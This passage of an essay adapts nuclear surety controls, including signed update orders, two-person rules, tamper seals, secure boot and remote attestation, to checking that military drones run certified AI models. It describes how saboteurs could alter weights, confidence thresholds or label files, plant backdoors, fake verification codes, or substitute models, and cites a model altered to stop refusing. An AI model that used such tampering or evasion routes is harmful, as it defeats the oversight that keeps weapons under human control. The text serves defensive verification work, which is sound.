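Updating missile software already requires something close to an authenticated order. Under Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026), an operations office and a safety office give final approval for new software that commands or targets the missiles. The command then sends a deployment order through its command center. Before a unit installs the software, it must have an authorization letter and check the version and certification status against two official databases. A separate letter lists the current targeting disks and those that units should replace or destroy. If a unit loads the wrong software, it must load the correct version and report the incident as soon as possible. It must also consider taking the missile off alert and making it safe.

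A drone's update order has to be a file that the drone can check by itself. Suppose order 42 tells drones 1 to 500 to replace model 7 with model 8, gives the hashes of the new weights and settings, and expires at noon on Friday. The operations office and the safety office each sign the whole order, using private keys kept in separate devices. The drone accepts the order only if both signatures are valid. Theft of signing keys is a known risk with commercial software, but a thief who steals only one of these keys can't issue an order that the drone will accept.

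Signatures also avoid two weaknesses of sealed cards. They cover the text of the order, so an enemy who changes "model 8" to "model 6" invalidates both signatures. The drone needs only the public keys to check them, so an enemy who captures it learns nothing that would help forge an order.

The order number serves as a one-time code. Suppose order 41 installed model 7, which turned out to have a serious fault, and order 42 replaced it. An enemy who recorded order 41 could broadcast it again, with both signatures still valid, to reinstall the faulty model. A drone that stores the highest order number it has accepted will reject the repeat. But a drone that missed both orders would accept order 41 unless it had expired. The drone checks the expiry date against its own clock, so if it gets the time from satellite navigation signals, an enemy who fakes those signals could make an expired order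 look current.

The two offices should also change their signing keys on a schedule, perhaps once a year. They could send the new public keys in an order signed with the old private keys, and drones could accept either set for about a month. A longer overlap would let more drones receive the new keys in time but would also give a thief longer to use stolen ones. A drone that spends two years in a warehouse would be unable to verify any new orders, and a technician would have to update it by hand, as mechanics once did at every silo.

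### When the links are jammed

Nuclear forces have several ways to send an order in case communications fail. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) describes the aim as two physically distinct links between the president and the forces, both able to survive an attack. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States also once had a rocket that would broadcast launch codes to the forces if leaders could not send them any other way.

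Short messages also help. A submarine already has its missiles and sealed cards on board, so the order can be brief. A drone could similarly carry an approved spare model. Sending a 20-gigabyte model over a one-megabit-per-second link takes about 44 hours. An order to switch to the spare might need 200 bytes, which would take 16 seconds even at 100 bits per second.

A drone that misses an order to install a new model can usually keep using the old one. Missing an order to withdraw a model is worse, because the drone may go on using a model that its commanders know to be dangerous. One remedy is to let each model's approval expire unless headquarters renews it. With a 24-hour approval, a drone could use a withdrawn model for at most a day after losing contact. But an enemy could then stop the whole force by jamming it for a day. Only the permission to strike needs to expire, as in Oktenli's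 proposal for jammed drones, so the drones could still fly home.

Jamming might also cut off one of the two approvers. When a Minuteman launch command comes from a single launch center, the missile waits at least 30 minutes so that other centers have time to notice the command and cancel it. An update order with one signature could wait in the same way, but the delay is useful only if a cancellation can reach the drone. For the same reason, the U.S. Air Force normally requires crews to make a missile safe by hand if one center could launch it and no other could monitor and stop it.

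A unit that expects jamming could instead carry sealed cards in a safe with two locks. Each card would contain a one-time code that extends the approval on certain drones for another 24 hours. The drones would store only scrambled versions of the codes. Like the keys to encrypted weights, the codes would have to be too long to type, so each card might have a printed pattern for a scanner to read.

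The unit could then keep a withdrawn model in use, by mistake or on purpose. The Navy faced a similar choice with its Trident submarines. Their captains once had access to the combination of a safe they had to open to launch. A review after the Cold War recommended that Strategic Command hold the combination, which made an unauthorized launch harder but left the submarine more dependent on its radio. A drone force could compromise by issuing only two cards for each drone, so a unit could extend a withdrawn model's approval by at most 48 hours.

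## Two-person rules, tamper seals and custody of critical parts

A mechanic could compromise a drone that accepts only signed orders by replacing the part that checks the signatures. Nuclear forces have a similar problem, because people service, move and store a weapon system for years after it is certified. Between checks, the Air Force relies mainly on a rule that nobody works on the system alone, backed up by tamper seals and special custody of the most sensitive parts.

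### The no-lone zone

A no-lone zone is an area where the two-person concept applies because it contains a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical part. Units mark the zone at its internal entry points but not outside, presumably because an outside sign would show an intruder where to go.

Any two people do not make a two-person team. The U.S. Air Force requires each member to:

- hold certification under the personnel reliability program
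- know the surety requirements of the task
- be able to detect a wrong act or unauthorized procedure promptly
- have completed nuclear surety training
- have been assigned to the task

The ability to detect a wrong act is the hardest requirement to verify. Training ends with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent, and people repeat the training every 15 months. But most of the required topics are general, such as security and accident reporting. A good score therefore doesn't show that someone would notice a cable in the wrong socket, and their supervisor has to judge whether they would.

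Two people who have only interim reliability certification can't form a two-person team, and a guard at the entrance can't pair with someone inside. A specialist who doesn't qualify for a team needs an escort of two people who would recognize a wrong act. The two-person rule also covers the guards who control entry, so posting a lone sentry, like the one Agnew met in Germany in 1960, would break the rule today.

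A violation of the two-person rule occurs when a lone person in the zone has had enough time and physical closeness to tamper, whether or not there is evidence of tampering. A member of a larger team may go alone into a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is. An emergency can justify departing from the rule, but a war exercise can't. After a violation at a European base, a two-person team must find out whether anyone did anything unauthorized, inspect the critical parts and run any functional checks that exist for them.

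Two people who conspire can defeat these controls. The Air Force therefore adds split handling for some critical parts, so that no single person or team has access to the entire launch function.

### Who may apply, store and check a seal

A seal provides evidence that someone got in, but it doesn't keep anyone out. Air Force crews run wire through certain switches, covers, handles and levers, and close it with either a soft metal seal that a crimping tool stamps with a distinctive mark or a seal that locks itself permanently and carries a serial number. Units may use these wire seals only inside no-lone zones, so the seals support the two-person concept and do not replace it.

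A tamper detection indicator protects the inside of a critical part. It shows, either to the naked eye or with special equipment, whether someone has opened or activated the part. The NSA develops these indicators, and the Air Force Safety Center certifies them.

People who store tamper seals are not allowed to apply them. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), since replaced, already had this rule. Only two-person teams may apply seals or verify that they are intact. On an aircraft, the team checks the seal before and after any work near it, but a crew responding to an alert checks only afterwards.

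The European rules also require the chief of the loading crew to record each seal's mark or number in the aircraft's maintenance forms, with a signature, the date and the time. Staff must count the seals and stamping dies on any day they open the store, and at least once a month. They must make the markings on a used seal unreadable before throwing the seal away. Self-locking training seals must be a different color.

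If a two-person team sees a seal break during authorized work, it replaces the seal. If nobody knows how the seal broke, a two-person team must guard the item while the unit investigates, and the unit may reseal it only after checking that the system is intact. In Europe, the unit must at least search the aircraft again, inspect the weapons and release equipment, verify the loading procedures and check the weapons' status.

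Under one arrangement for maintenance at missile launch centers, a single qualified person may watch the door once all critical parts are out. The door is secured with two combination locks, one of which he can open. The maintenance team also puts a numbered wire seal on the door and confirms the number with someone off site, both when it applies the seal and when it deliberately breaks it. The team receives its seals daily and may not keep unused ones at the site, because an intruder could use one to hide a break-in.

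### How a part gains and loses certification

A part is critical if bypassing, activating or tampering with it could contribute to an unauthorized or accidental launch, or to an attack on the wrong target. The Safety Center and the Air Force's surety group designate these parts, and the NSA may request the designation for equipment it produces.

Design approval covers every part of a given type, but each part must also pass a check, which the Air Force calls OPCERT, before installation. The check verifies that the part works as its certified design should and that the system has protection against credible threats. Technicians must repeat it whenever two-person control has lapsed. Each critical part has an identifying label or tag. The U.S. Air Force's *Critical Components* (1993) required units to remove or cover the label when the part was not certified for use, and current rules still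 require them to cover it.

A certified part can stay certified in storage if the unit either protects it with tamper indicators or keeps it in an approved vault or container inside a no-lone zone. The second option uses motion and door detectors that report to a staffed post elsewhere. Each entrance has two locks, and no one person can open both. In transit, the part travels with the military courier service, protected by a two-person team or by tamper indicators.

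Tamper indicators can't replace two-person control of a part that has carried a working code nobody can overwrite. An indicator might reveal that someone had opened the part, but by then that person would have the code.

An improperly stored part loses its certification unless an investigation rules out tampering. Connecting a part to uncertified equipment also voids its certification, even if nothing seems to have changed. When a unit retires a coded part, it must remove the codes before ending two-person control.

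### Tests of 244 seals

A seal's value depends on how hard it is to open and restore without leaving signs. A team led by physicist Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing this. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 seals, and the team defeated all of them. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 more with the same result.

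*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reported on 244 seal designs that the team had studied closely. Defeating a seal meant removing it and then resealing with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of the first attack | $78 | $5 |
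| Cost of each later attack on the same type | 62 cents | 5 cents |

The team could defeat every seal within about 30 minutes. Forty-six of the designs were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards, the monitoring of nuclear material. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious damage. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) states more generally that defeating a seal is mostly a matter of fooling people.

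About 60 percent of the attacks had simple, cheap remedies, and another 30 percent had harder ones. *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, from Argonne National Laboratory, where Johnston later worked, gives the second figure as 27 percent. Most of the remedies changed how people installed and checked the seal. One was to give inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one in front of them, which few had. But Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never adopted even the simple remedies.

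Johnston also proposed a different kind of seal, which holds a secret code and erases it as soon as someone opens the container. An intruder then has no evidence to hide, and a counterfeit is useless without the code. With a two-byte code, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. Inspectors have to report the code to headquarters, so they can't claim to have checked a seal they never looked at. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8.

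The times in the table are for a practiced attacker working alone and undisturbed, and they don't measure how often trained staff would miss the tampering. Johnston tested how well people detect fakes and tampering in two smaller experiments. In one, the team stamped clay with modern brass seals and counterfeited the impressions with materials available in ancient times. Volunteers who had no instruction in spotting fakes were wrong nearly a third of the time. In the other, 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference examined food and drug packages, some of which a student had quickly tampered with, and did no better than chance. That result may not apply to numbered seals, whose details are recorded in a logbook.

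Johnston believes that seals can work well if inspectors know the likely attacks on their seal and practice finding them. The 2013 Air Force rules required crews to learn to recognize the markings, which should help against a crude copy but isn't the practice Johnston describes. An attacker would first have to get past the two-person concept, and Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that one defeated seal doesn't mean a whole security program has failed. Still, a 43-second attack could fit into a brief lapse of attention, so an intact seal is weak evidence that nothing happened after a two-person violation.

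### Laptops, ports and spare boards

Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, warned that computers and storage media are often highly vulnerable to physical tampering. A drone contains both, and many people handle it. Under the Air Force's definition, its critical parts would include the processor, the memory that holds the weights and settings, the chip that checks signatures and any gate that controls the weapon.

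The maintenance laptop probably needs more protection than any single drone. If it services 20 drones a day, a saboteur who alters it on Monday could reach 100 by Friday. The U.S. Air Force bans uncertified test equipment on loaded missiles. If applied to drones, its rule on uncertified connections would decertify a drone's processor as soon as a mechanic plugged in an ordinary laptop. A drone force could follow that rule by using a dedicated loading device with no wireless link, treating it as a critical part and storing it behind two locks. Mechanics would need a separate device for routine jobs such as reading engine data, and it should connect to a port with no path to the model.

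Numbered seals could cover the ports that do reach the model, but they would not detect changes made by radio. They would also break by accident. Suppose a force has 500 drones with two seals each, and vibration breaks one seal in 200 every day. If two people need two hours to investigate each break, the five breaks a day would take 20 hours of labor, and tired crews may start resealing drones without inspecting them. A saboteur could also ground many drones by cutting their seals and changing nothing else.

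Even if its seal is intact, a spare processor board that has been stored for a year still has the model someone loaded before packing it, and the force may have withdrawn that model since. It would be safer to store boards without a model, label them as uncertified and check each one after installation. The people who look after the stock should not also install the boards.

A captured drone that troops later recover should lose its certification, because nobody can rule out tampering. It is safer to replace the processor, the memory and any keys than to just reload the software, since an altered chip could still report that nothing is wrong. This is true even if the drone has anti-tamper electronics, which might show that someone had opened it. The same applies to a drone that made a forced landing and spent an hour out of sight, even if its seals look perfect. A drone that flew its route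 and came straight back is a much smaller worry, because nobody could have touched it in the air.

### Can a second person spot the wrong model?

The Air Force lets mechanics do minor jobs on an aircraft with nuclear weapons aboard, such as towing it, checking its lights and loading software into its control processors. Loading software must follow approved instructions and must not involve the weapon's connection to the aircraft. On a drone whose model selects targets, though, loading the model may be the most sensitive maintenance job.

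A model update is also very hard to supervise by watching. An observer can see a skipped step or a misplaced tool during work on a bomb, but sees only a progress bar during a model update. The wrong model may have the same file name and 20-gigabyte size as the right one. A second technician who can't tell them apart does not meet the Air Force's standard for a two-person team, however reliable and well trained he is.

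Settings are easier to check because people can read them. A display could show the permitted target classes, the patrol area and the confidence needed to report a target in plain words. The second technician would compare these with his own copy of the order. He would have a good chance of noticing if the display showed a required confidence of 50 percent when the order specified 95.

Test pictures would catch some wrong models. If two versions give different answers on 5 percent of pictures, a random set of 20 would miss the difference about 36 percent of the time, and a set of 100 would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Pictures on which the versions are known to disagree would work better. But none of these tests would reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the pictures.

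To identify the weights, the second technician needs a tool of his own. If the mechanic's laptop both loads the model and displays the result, a rigged laptop can load one model and show the name of another. A better check would resemble the one for Minuteman codes, in which technicians compare verification numbers without seeing the code:

1. After loading, the second technician's device sends the drone a new random number.
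2. The drone computes a hash of that number together with its weights and settings, and shows a six-digit code derived from the hash.
3. The technician reads the code to headquarters, which has made the same calculation with the approved files but has not told him the answer.
4. Headquarters replies that the code is right or wrong.

A wrong model would produce the right six-digit code by luck about once in a million tries. Without the random number, the code for each model would never change, and a saboteur could make small changes to a bad model until its code matched, which would take only about a million attempts on a computer. Withholding the expected code from the technician works like the code in Johnston's seal, because the technician can't report a result without looking at the display. A simple green light would be quicker, but people might trust it as blindly as the inspectors trusted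 their electronic readers.

This procedure makes a second person useful again, at least as a check against a careless mechanic or a rigged laptop. It can't expose a drone rigged to compute the code from a clean copy of the approved files while running a different model.

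## Checking that a fielded machine runs the certified model

A drone altered to fake its verification code can fool a second technician, so the machine has to check its own software as it starts, before any other program can interfere. The Department of the Air Force requires this check for nuclear weapon software, and its rules cover the software's transfer to the weapon, loading and execution.

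### Loading nuclear software

Critical software sent by radio, or over any line outside the weapon system's immediate control, needs encryption, a digital signature or similar protection. Without it, any system that could alter the software on the way may need cross-check analysis. Flash drives and other rewritable media need encryption, signatures or hashes that would reveal tampering. A developer who uses write-once discs must close each disc after a single recording session, so that nobody can add to it, and compare the copy with the original bit for bit. The comparison must use a different program from the one that wrote the disc, presumably because a faulty program could miss its own errors.

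The machine has to follow these rules when it starts:

1. It fills its working memory with zeros or a known pattern before the main program runs.
2. It loads and verifies all instructions, programming files and initialization files before it executes the software.
3. It reports the result to the crew.
4. It treats the load as failed until it receives a report of success.

The assumption of failure matters if the checking program crashes or a cable breaks, because the system then receives no report and treats the load as failed.

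If the software later detects an unauthorized change to its executable code, it must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state. The memory that holds instructions and constants must also be read-only.

The rule on changes during operation would need new wording for AI. It mentions only executable code, and a model's weights are data that the code reads. An attacker who altered the weights in memory could change what the drone attacks without changing the code. On a drone, an unauthorized change to the weights or settings should have the same consequence as a change to the code.

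### A signed list of files

Some model suppliers already sign their files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The supplier lists the model's files with a hash for each and signs the list. Checking the signature and the hashes then reveals any change to the list or the files. The list can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. NVIDIA signs every model version in its catalogue this way.

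A model's signature offers protection only if someone checks it. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), project lead Mihai Maruseac hoped that model-loading software might one day refuse any model whose signature fails the check. A drone force would need its own loader to do this from the start.

Governments have begun to give similar advice. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, advises organizations to require a bill of materials (an inventory of components) for AI systems, validate models when they retrieve them, and keep monitoring their performance. It also warns that hashes and signatures only check data against its source, so they miss changes made before publication. According to CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into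 new territory* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have published minimum contents for such an inventory, but compliance is voluntary. The NSA (2025) considers both training data and the data a system uses in operation vital parts of the supply chain. On a drone, the operational data would include maps.

An inventory helps people decide what belongs on the signed list, but the machine can check only items that have a hash. A drone's list would have to go well beyond the model's own files:

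| Item on the list | What an unapproved change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Make the model recognize different targets |
| Settings | Make it report targets at lower confidence |
| Written instructions | Make it ignore parked vehicles |
| Label file | Rename "ambulance" as "armored vehicle" |
| Image-preparation code | Feed the model distorted pictures |
| Runtime libraries and drivers | Change the model's arithmetic |
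| Maps | Remove a protected hospital |
| Operating system and loader | Skip all the other checks |

The label file may be the easiest to overlook. A model usually outputs a number for each class, and a short text file names the classes. A saboteur with no knowledge of AI could swap two lines of that file and make the system label ambulances as armored vehicles.

### A changed confidence threshold

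Suppose a drone's approved settings require the model to be at least 95 percent confident before the drone reports a vehicle as armored, and someone lowers that threshold to 50 percent. The weights still match their approved hash, so checking only the weights would not detect the change.

Suppose the drone passes 1,000 civilian trucks, and the model classifies 2 of them as armored with at least 95 percent confidence and 40 with at least 50 percent confidence. The edit would raise the number of false reports from 2 to 40.

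A signed list that includes the settings file catches this edit, because the file's hash no longer matches. But many programs also read settings from other places. A second file may override the first, or a mechanic may type an option into the command that starts the program. Whether a check catches the change depends on what it covers:

| How someone lowers the threshold | Weights only | All listed files | All listed files, no others allowed | Settings in use |
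|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the settings file | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Adds a file that overrides it | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Types an option at start-up | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for checking its signed models, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. IBM still labels the feature experimental. To catch the typed option, the drone has to collect the settings from every source, write the final values into one record and hash that record just before the model starts.

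Some settings, such as the patrol area, have to change with each mission. These belong in the signed mission order, and the certified list can set limits on them. If the list allows thresholds from 90 to 99 percent, the loader should reject an order that sets 50 percent, even if its signature is valid.

### Compressed copies, instructions and libraries

Quantizing a 20-gigabyte model by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it to 5 gigabytes, which suits a small processor. The compressed copy has a different hash, so the drone will reject it unless it has its own entry on the list.

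A compressed copy should get that entry only after its own tests, because compression affects some models more than others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with their 8-bit copies. One small model's score on a mathematics test fell from about 20 percent to 15, while a larger model from the same family lost nothing. OpenSSF plans to let suppliers sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. The statement would record where the copy came from, but not whether it is still fit for use.

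Compression can also happen after the file check. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used 4-bit versions of three language models. They produced two of these by changing a start-up option, which made the runtime software compress the weights as it loaded them. If this happened on a drone, every stored file would match its approved hash, but the model in memory would differ from the approved one. This is another reason to hash the settings in use.

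Written instructions can matter more than small changes to the weights. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI services that write and edit code in *CertClaim*. They ran one model in nine configurations that its supplier might legitimately use, varying the instructions, reasoning mode and other settings. They also ran versions with altered weights, including a 4-bit copy and one modified so that it no longer refused harmful requests. On the researchers' scale, three of the permitted configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three of the altered models were only 1.7 to 3.1 units from it. Coding agents differ greatly from target-recognition systems, but the result is a good argument against signing only the weights and leaving the rest to the operators.

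Faults in the software that runs a model can do as much damage. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing its most likely next words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A check of the weights would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the runtime software.

### From power-on to the first image

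A list of hashes is useless if an attacker controls the program that checks it. The check therefore starts with a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. This program verifies the signature on the loader, the loader verifies the operating system, and the operating system verifies the list and every file on it. Engineers call this chain secure boot, and the Department of the Air Force requires it for nuclear software.

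A drone should hash the model's weights as they enter memory. If it hashes the file in storage and then reads it again to load it, someone could swap the file between the two readings. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a 20-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds, which is tolerable before takeoff.

### Reporting to a distant verifier

Secure boot tells the drone that its software is approved, but headquarters may want evidence too. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that signatures on stored model files do not cover what the model later produces. Remote attestation narrows this gap. It is a signed report from a machine's hardware stating which software it has loaded, and it typically works as follows:

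1. As the drone starts, each program hashes the next item before running or using it, and sends the hash to a security chip.
2. The chip combines the new hash with its existing record. Software can add to the record but can't erase anything from it.
3. Headquarters sends the drone a random number.
4. The chip signs the number and the record with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. Headquarters checks the signature and compares the record with the one that the approved configuration would produce.

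This defeats the trick of computing an answer from clean files while running something else, because the program performing the trick would have to load first and its hash would be in the record. All of this assumes that the chip is trustworthy and nobody can extract its key.

A rigged drone might instead pass the question to a clean drone and return the clean drone's answer. Headquarters can prevent this by giving every chip its own key and recording which airframe carries each chip. It also needs an approved record for each permitted combination of hardware and software, or an ordinary repair could make a clean drone look suspicious.

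The report itself is short, perhaps 200 bytes, but protecting the whole calculation inside secure hardware slows it down. Cai and colleagues ran a small language model on a server chip with and without such protection. The protection cut output by about 15 percent when the chip handled one request at a time and by 3 percent when it handled 64. A drone usually handles one stream of images, so the 15 percent figure is probably the better guide.

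### Checks during the mission

Attestation covers what the drone loaded at startup. An attacker who breaks in later through a flaw in approved software may leave that record unchanged, so the drone has to keep checking its software while it runs.

It can do this without stopping to hash all 20 gigabytes at once. Suppose the list has 20,000 hashes, one for each megabyte of weights. A background program that checks 100 megabytes a second would check the whole model in 200 seconds and find a single altered block after about 100 seconds on average. It should check the blocks in a random order, so that an attacker can't restore each one just before its turn. A model that identifies ten images a second could still process about 1,000 images with altered weights, on average, before the program found the change. Stopping every strike by an altered model would require another check immediately before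 each strike, at least of the settings and the software that handles the request.

An attacker might also disable the background program. The Department of the Air Force describes a small device that sits between the main processor and the weapon and checks for a regular "keep alive" message. If the messages stop for a set time, the device deactivates all critical functions. The certified gate on a drone could guard against this attack by doing the same when the integrity checks stop reporting. The messages would have to be hard to forge, because the attacker may control the processor that sends them.

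A nuclear weapon's safe state mostly consists of stopping critical signals. A drone in its safe state must also stay in the air, so it should turn off the firing circuit and hand control to a simple autopilot that can fly it home without the AI model.

### Recognizing a model by its outputs

Some military users will run models on a supplier's servers, where they can't hash anything and see only a model's name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the supplier may change the weights, instructions, filters or hardware behind that name without notice. Over two months, they recorded the identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers 69,600 times, across six model names. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, referred to a stable enough configuration.

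A user can ask the supplier for attestation or try to recognize the model from its answers. The simpler ways to recognize it don't work well. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text by four models from text by their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had distinguished entirely different models with about 98 percent accuracy. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give a false one.

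Statistical tests compare many answers from the model being checked with answers from a reference model. Cai and colleagues found that one such test lost its power to detect a compressed copy when the copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a different test and tries it on compressed, retrained and replaced models. That test typically needs 100 reference answers for every question, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it could not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

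*KBF* (2026) tests for model substitution by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers tried and raised no false alarms on the reference models. It also found that 7 of 28 services reselling access to models provided one that did not match the model they claimed to offer.

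Those results look less reliable when settings change. Lu and colleagues used the same test on a service that was running the model it claimed, but with reasoning switched on. The test wrongly rejected the service in 67.5 percent of audits. The other five established methods they tried also wrongly rejected honest services in at least one permitted configuration.

Their remedy resembles the signed list. The supplier declares every configuration it may use, and the auditor records how the model behaves in each. The service passes only if a single declared configuration is consistent with all the evidence. This prevents a substitute from passing by matching one configuration on some tests and another on the rest.

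Lu and colleagues tested this method on eight claimed models, using 44 models in total and about 37,000 runs of coding tasks. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method detected 97 percent of substitutes on average. It did worse with merged models, which average the approved weights with those of a closely related model. A merged model looked more suspicious than a genuine one in about 88 percent of comparisons, while guessing would give 50 percent.

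More data does not fix a test that uses the wrong reference. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, false alarms rose from 24 to 37 percent as they increased the number of tasks fourfold. The extra data made a harmless difference in settings easier to detect, and the test flagged it as fraud. A drone force could make the same mistake by collecting reference results only in normal mode and then auditing drones in an approved low-power mode.

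### When identical runs give different outputs

A model often gives different answers to the same input, which complicates the obvious check of running the approved model and comparing its answer with the fielded machine's. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large language model answered the same question 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and produced 80 different outputs. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and also ran the same models themselves, no answers matched exactly.

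The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,010. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

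Karvonen and colleagues designed their method to tolerate this. A language model usually picks each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. If the supplier and the verifier start from the same random seed, they should get nearly the same tokens. The verifier runs the supplier's answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token scores below the copy's own top choice. When the configuration is right, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, so the verifier relies on the average over many tokens.

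The researchers tested three models and allowed about 1 percent false alarms. On some models, they detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Compressing only the model's short-term memory to 8 bits was subtler and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the largest model, the basic method sometimes missed the smallest changes if the supplier and verifier used different types of chip. Using the same chip and software solved the problem.

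A second version of the method compares compressed summaries of the model's internal activity. It can detect 4-bit compression with two tokens, but the supplier has to record and send the summaries.

At a few dollars per million tokens, a spot check of 5,000 tokens costs a cent or two. But the verifier needs the weights, which the supplier of a closed model may refuse to share, and the supplier has to cooperate in using a shared random seed. Without a shared seed, a user can still test the model with its random choices switched off, but a dishonest supplier could run the certified model only for such tests.

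Drones may be easier to check than servers. A drone can use one type of chip and process one image at a time, and on fixed hardware engineers can write software that gives exactly the same result on every run. The drone could record its images, settings and reports, and technicians could replay them on a reference machine after it lands. A single report of a truck that the model was only 62 percent confident was armored would expose the changed threshold. The replay comes too late to prevent a strike, though, and it can't reveal a hidden behavior whose trigger never appeared.

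### The cost of refusing to start

Nuclear practice treats blocking authorized use as a failure too. The Department of Energy tells its researchers to minimize the overall risk of deliberate unauthorized use and denial of authorized use, rather than either one alone.

Suppose a force launches 2,000 drones and the checks raise a false alarm in 0.1 percent of starts. On average, two healthy drones will stay on the ground. Keeping five spare drones seems a small burden, and if the false alarms are independent, it would cover the losses in about 98 percent of launches.

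If headquarters issued a faulty list once in 1,000 launches and it grounded all 2,000 drones, the average would still be two refusals per launch, but spare drones would not help because they would have the same list. The force could reduce this risk by trying each new list on 20 drones first and keeping the previous list valid until those 20 had started normally. A jump from the routine two refusals to 20 in one launch should also prompt a different response, because it would almost certainly have a common cause, such as a bad list or an attack.

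Crews that see frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. If one in every 100,000 starts involves a drone that someone has tampered with, crews will see about 100 false alarms for each real one.

Repeating the check removes many false alarms. If half of them come from brief faults, such as a bad reading from storage, a second check will clear nearly all of those. A wrong file fails the hash check every time, so repetition doesn't help an attacker and the check doesn't need a PAL's limit on tries. If the second check fails too, the drone can reload the file from a protected spare copy and check again. Better memory also reduces false alarms. The Department of the Air Force requires working memory that corrects any single flipped bit and detects two, so most random errors would never reach the hash check.

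Output tests are too prone to error to justify grounding a drone on their results alone. A test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag about 20 drones in a healthy fleet of 2,000. It would be better to use the results to choose which drones technicians examine first.

If a drone still fails after a reload, the force has three main options:

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
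|---|---|---|
| Ground the drone | The force loses a healthy drone | The altered configuration does nothing |
| Let it fly without firing | It can still scout and relay messages | It can't fire, but it may send false reports or crash |
| Let an operator override the check | The drone returns to full use | The altered configuration gets a working weapon |

It is best to ground a drone that fails the check before takeoff, when a spare can usually replace it. A drone that fails the check in the air should fly home and lose its permission to fire. It shouldn't scout targets for other weapons, because a strike based on its false reports could be as harmful as one of its own.

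Overriding a hash mismatch is hard to justify because the operator can see that something has changed, but usually not whether the change is harmless. An attacker who wants to run an altered model would need only one hurried operator to approve it. A safer form of override would let the operator choose among approved configurations, such as an older model that passes its checks. If a force allows a full override, it should require two people to approve it, limit it to one drone and one mission, and record the reason.

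An enemy who can corrupt the drones' files can exploit strict checks to ground many of them. Without the checks, however, that enemy could send the same drones into battle with files of his choosing, which is worse.

### Refusals under jamming

Jamming cuts off attestation but leaves the drone's own checks intact, because it can verify its list and hash its weights without a radio.

If the nuclear rule of treating a check as failed until it succeeds also applied to replies from headquarters, a jammer could disarm the whole fleet. A failed hash is evidence about the drone, so it should have different consequences from a missing reply, which is evidence about the radio link.

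The force could therefore apply the strict rule before takeoff, when the drone can send its attestation report by cable. Headquarters would return a signed pass valid for the mission. In the air, the drone could keep its permission to fire until the pass expired, as long as it kept passing its own checks. If it failed one, it would lose that permission at once, with or without a link.

The remaining danger is that an enemy breaks into a drone's software and jams its radio to hide the change. Headquarters then cannot detect it, so security depends entirely on the background checks and the gate.

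Jamming also weakens the case for an operator override. If the link returns for a few seconds, an operator may feel pressed to restore a drone's permission to fire before the link drops again. He would have no time to get a new attestation report, so his only evidence would be the drone's failed check. The drone should fly home, where technicians can connect a cable and find out what changed.

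## Inspecting units and sampling the stock

Automated checks can establish which files a drone has loaded, but not whether the unit's guards could stop a thief or whether its mechanics follow the rules when nobody is watching. Nuclear forces check their own guards and mechanics through the nuclear surety inspection, a periodic graded examination of whether a unit follows the rules for nuclear weapons. Technicians also take apart a random sample of the weapons to find hidden faults.

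### Who inspects and what they grade

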